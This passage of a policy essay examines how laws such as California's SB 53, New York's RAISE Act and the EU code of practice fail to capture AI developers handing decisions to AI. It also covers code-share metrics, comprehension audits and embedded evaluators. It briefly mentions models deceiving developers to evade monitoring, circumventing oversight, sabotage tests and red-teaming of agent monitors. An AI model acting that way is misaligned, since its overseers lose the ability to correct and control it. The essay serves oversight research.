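The right-hand column covers substitution, where AI takes over human decisions. A company could let AI do everything in the middle column and still keep people in charge, as long as they understood what they approved. Approval without that understanding is nominal review. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI's work to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to follow. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

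The middle column can also limit the choices in the right-hand column, because an AI system that ranks experiment ideas can determine which ones a research director sees.

### What developers must already report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover what companies do with their most capable ("frontier") models before releasing them. Both laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

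| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Published plan | How the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | None on internal use specifically |
| Report to officials | A summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months | The same | A report on each model by the time of its release, including how the developer uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate models |
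| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Must it report that AI has taken over a human decision role? | No | No | Not expressly |

The two American laws are similar because New York amended its act to match California's. Both let the developer and the state agree on a different reporting schedule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from its public records law, according to a digest of the bill from Plural Policy.

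These summaries are about catastrophic risk rather than who makes decisions. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to very large financial losses. Suppose Juniper, an invented AI developer, lets its model approve changes to its own training software. If Juniper judges that this is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, its summary could say so without mentioning that engineers used to approve the changes.

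Both laws also require the published plan to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. This requirement covers a model that evades its reviewers, but not a company's decision to remove them.

Incident reports under the RAISE Act leave the same gap, because a deliberate handover of decisions to AI that causes no visible harm is not an incident. The Act requires developers to report certain safety incidents and say whether they involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

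The EU code comes closest to covering decision roles. But a developer could truthfully write that it uses a model "to evaluate other models" without saying whether a person still accepts or rejects the evaluation. The report is also due only when the developer releases the model, and the developer may have used the model for research months earlier.

### Why the share of code says little

Developers quote the share of their new code that AI writes more often than any other figure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all put it at 75% or more in 2026, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, added that engineers had approved the code.

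The share of code written by AI can rise without people doing any less. Suppose Juniper's engineers write 100,000 lines a month, and AI then adds 400,000 lines, mostly routine tests. AI now writes 80% of the code, although the engineers write as much as before and approve every change. The next month, Juniper lets the AI system approve its own changes. The published figure is still 80%, even though AI has replaced the engineers in approving those changes.

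Counting lines of code also gives a line in a routine test the same weight as the line that sets what a model is rewarded for.

Knowing that a person reviewed the code helps only a little. Bodkin and colleagues compared code review in open-source AI projects in early 2024 and mid-2026. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of proposed changes with no detected use of AI in both periods. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate, and to 36% for changes that used AI.

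Those falls could have happened without reviewers becoming careless. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so if reviewers had simply written as many comments as before, the rate would have dropped to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers would also comment less on cleaner code. Even so, each reviewer's attention was probably spread over more code, and a form that recorded only whether a person had reviewed each change would have shown almost no difference.

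Anthropic has published a more useful figure, which Bodkin and colleagues also report. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output. This definition describes the person's role, but the figure doesn't show which decisions it covers or whether the approver understood them.

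Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are even less relevant to who makes decisions, and experts disagree about how to calculate them. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough.

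The evaluation group METR has since examined Anthropic from the inside. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought in October 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly because AI helped researchers with their work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This suggests that people at Anthropic still made the largest research choices, but it does not show whether the same was true at other companies.

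### Measures that come closer to decisions

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation in AI research. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Six of the measures relate to decision roles.

| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of staff after each major decision | Whether AI proposed the options, or staff adopted its advice almost unchanged | Staff may play down AI's part |
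| List of AI permissions | Which actions AI may take without a person's approval | Practice may differ from the written rule |
| Record of researchers' time | How long people spend checking AI's work | Time spent is not quality, and tracking invades privacy |
| Defects found, by level of review | How many errors got past reviewers | Companies may define a defect differently |
| Tests with an AI system told to sabotage research | How often the company's safeguards catch it | An artificial setting |
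| Computing costs as a share of research spending | A shift from staff to machines | Larger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |

The permission list would be the best basis for a disclosure duty, because companies already have to decide what their AI systems may do. A dated entry could record that an engineer had to approve changes to Juniper's training software until 3 March, and that no approval has been needed since. Regulators would then know both who used to decide and who decides now. The survey could show whether people who kept their formal authority still used it.

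Companies would collect nearly all of this information themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Most of the measures also describe changes that have already happened. A company could automate nearly every task but still depend on people to set the direction of research. Automating that last role might barely change the figures but could greatly speed up progress.

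None of the six directly tests whether the person who approves a piece of work understands it. Bodkin and colleagues would test this with a "comprehension audit", similar to an oral exam. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. Together, they must be able to explain how the work was designed and what the results were. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field knows. If they fail, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on that work until they have filled the gap in their understanding.

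If a share *f* of all such work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 17 audits a quarter, this is about 99% if *f* is 25%, but only 58% if *f* is 5%. Auditors would have to pick the riskiest work to find rarer failures reliably.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the method. They estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the work of giving auditors access. This would be a small burden for a large AI company, but it may be hard to find auditors who can follow the research and don't depend on the company.

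### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that a company's own reports have limits. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in September 2026 (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His remedy, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

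Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making such access a legal requirement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, with government power to block a release or internal use;
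- evaluators embedded in every frontier company;
- a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next;
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The principles, as Stanton reports them, don't call for a record of the decisions that people have handed to AI. Embedded evaluators could compile one by comparing a permission list with the logs and talking to the staff involved. Outsiders with deep access can find gaps in a company's safeguards, as METR did in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

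The most serious objection is that evaluators can't make a company do anything. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong argument against voluntary access, which a company could withdraw after a critical report, but a weaker one against the November proposal, which would let the government block a model.

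Current American policy relies on voluntary measures. Six AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". New York considered requiring outside audits but dropped the requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At the federal level, Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

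Companies can also object that each outside evaluator is one more person who could leak a training method or have an account stolen. But checking who approves code requires only permission lists, logs and interviews, so a company could limit evaluators to those and withhold the model itself. The information is still sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of major decisions as highly sensitive because it would reveal strategy, and they suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. With so few frontier companies, though, a total might not hide much about each one.

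Another objection is regulatory capture, which can mean that leading companies may shape rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could afford to host a team of evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would exempt small companies, but large ones would still have an incentive to propose rules they already meet.

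The other problem is that evaluators may come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Bodkin and colleagues point out that few companies need evaluators, and that an evaluator may rely on them for income or continued access. They suggest compulsory audits in which the company does not choose its auditor. A state could apply the same rule to embedded evaluators and fund them with a fee on the companies.

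Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. On that view, a record of handovers would be useful mainly as evidence that a company or country was keeping to the agreed pace.

### Reporting often enough

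An annual report may be frequent enough for an insurer that hands its claims decisions to AI over several years, but AI research changes faster. METR measures what AI models can do by timing hired programmers on various tasks, according to Understanding AI, and then finding the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks and had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models.

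At that rate, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to roughly 270, or almost seven working weeks. It would grow about 1.8-fold between two quarterly reports. If an AI developer handed a decision over to AI on 1 January and reported on the yearly schedule in New York's AI Labor Information Act, the state would learn of it 14 months later, when models could handle tasks about 15 times as long.

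These figures show only how fast handovers could happen. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to approve a training run, and a company can leave a decision to its staff however capable its models become. The trend could also slow. But published figures on actual use have risen quickly too. Alphabet reported that 50% of Google's code was AI-written in the results it presented early in 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, and Pichai gave a figure of 75% in a keynote later that year.

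California already requires quarterly summaries, and New York will from January. These would reveal most changes within a few months, but three months is a long time if a company can start using a new model to develop its successor within two weeks. According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later ones.

An event notice would be faster. The start of training or internal use triggers Amodei's proposed risk assessment, but a company can also change what an existing model is allowed to do. A second trigger could apply when a company first lets AI make one of a few listed decisions without a person's approval, such as starting a large training run, changing the software that monitors AI agents or accepting a safety assessment. The notice would need to state only the decision, who made it before, who or what makes it now,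 and the date. If Juniper had to file within three days of finishing a model and then wait until day 14 to use it, the regulator would have at least 11 days to send in an evaluator before the handover took effect.
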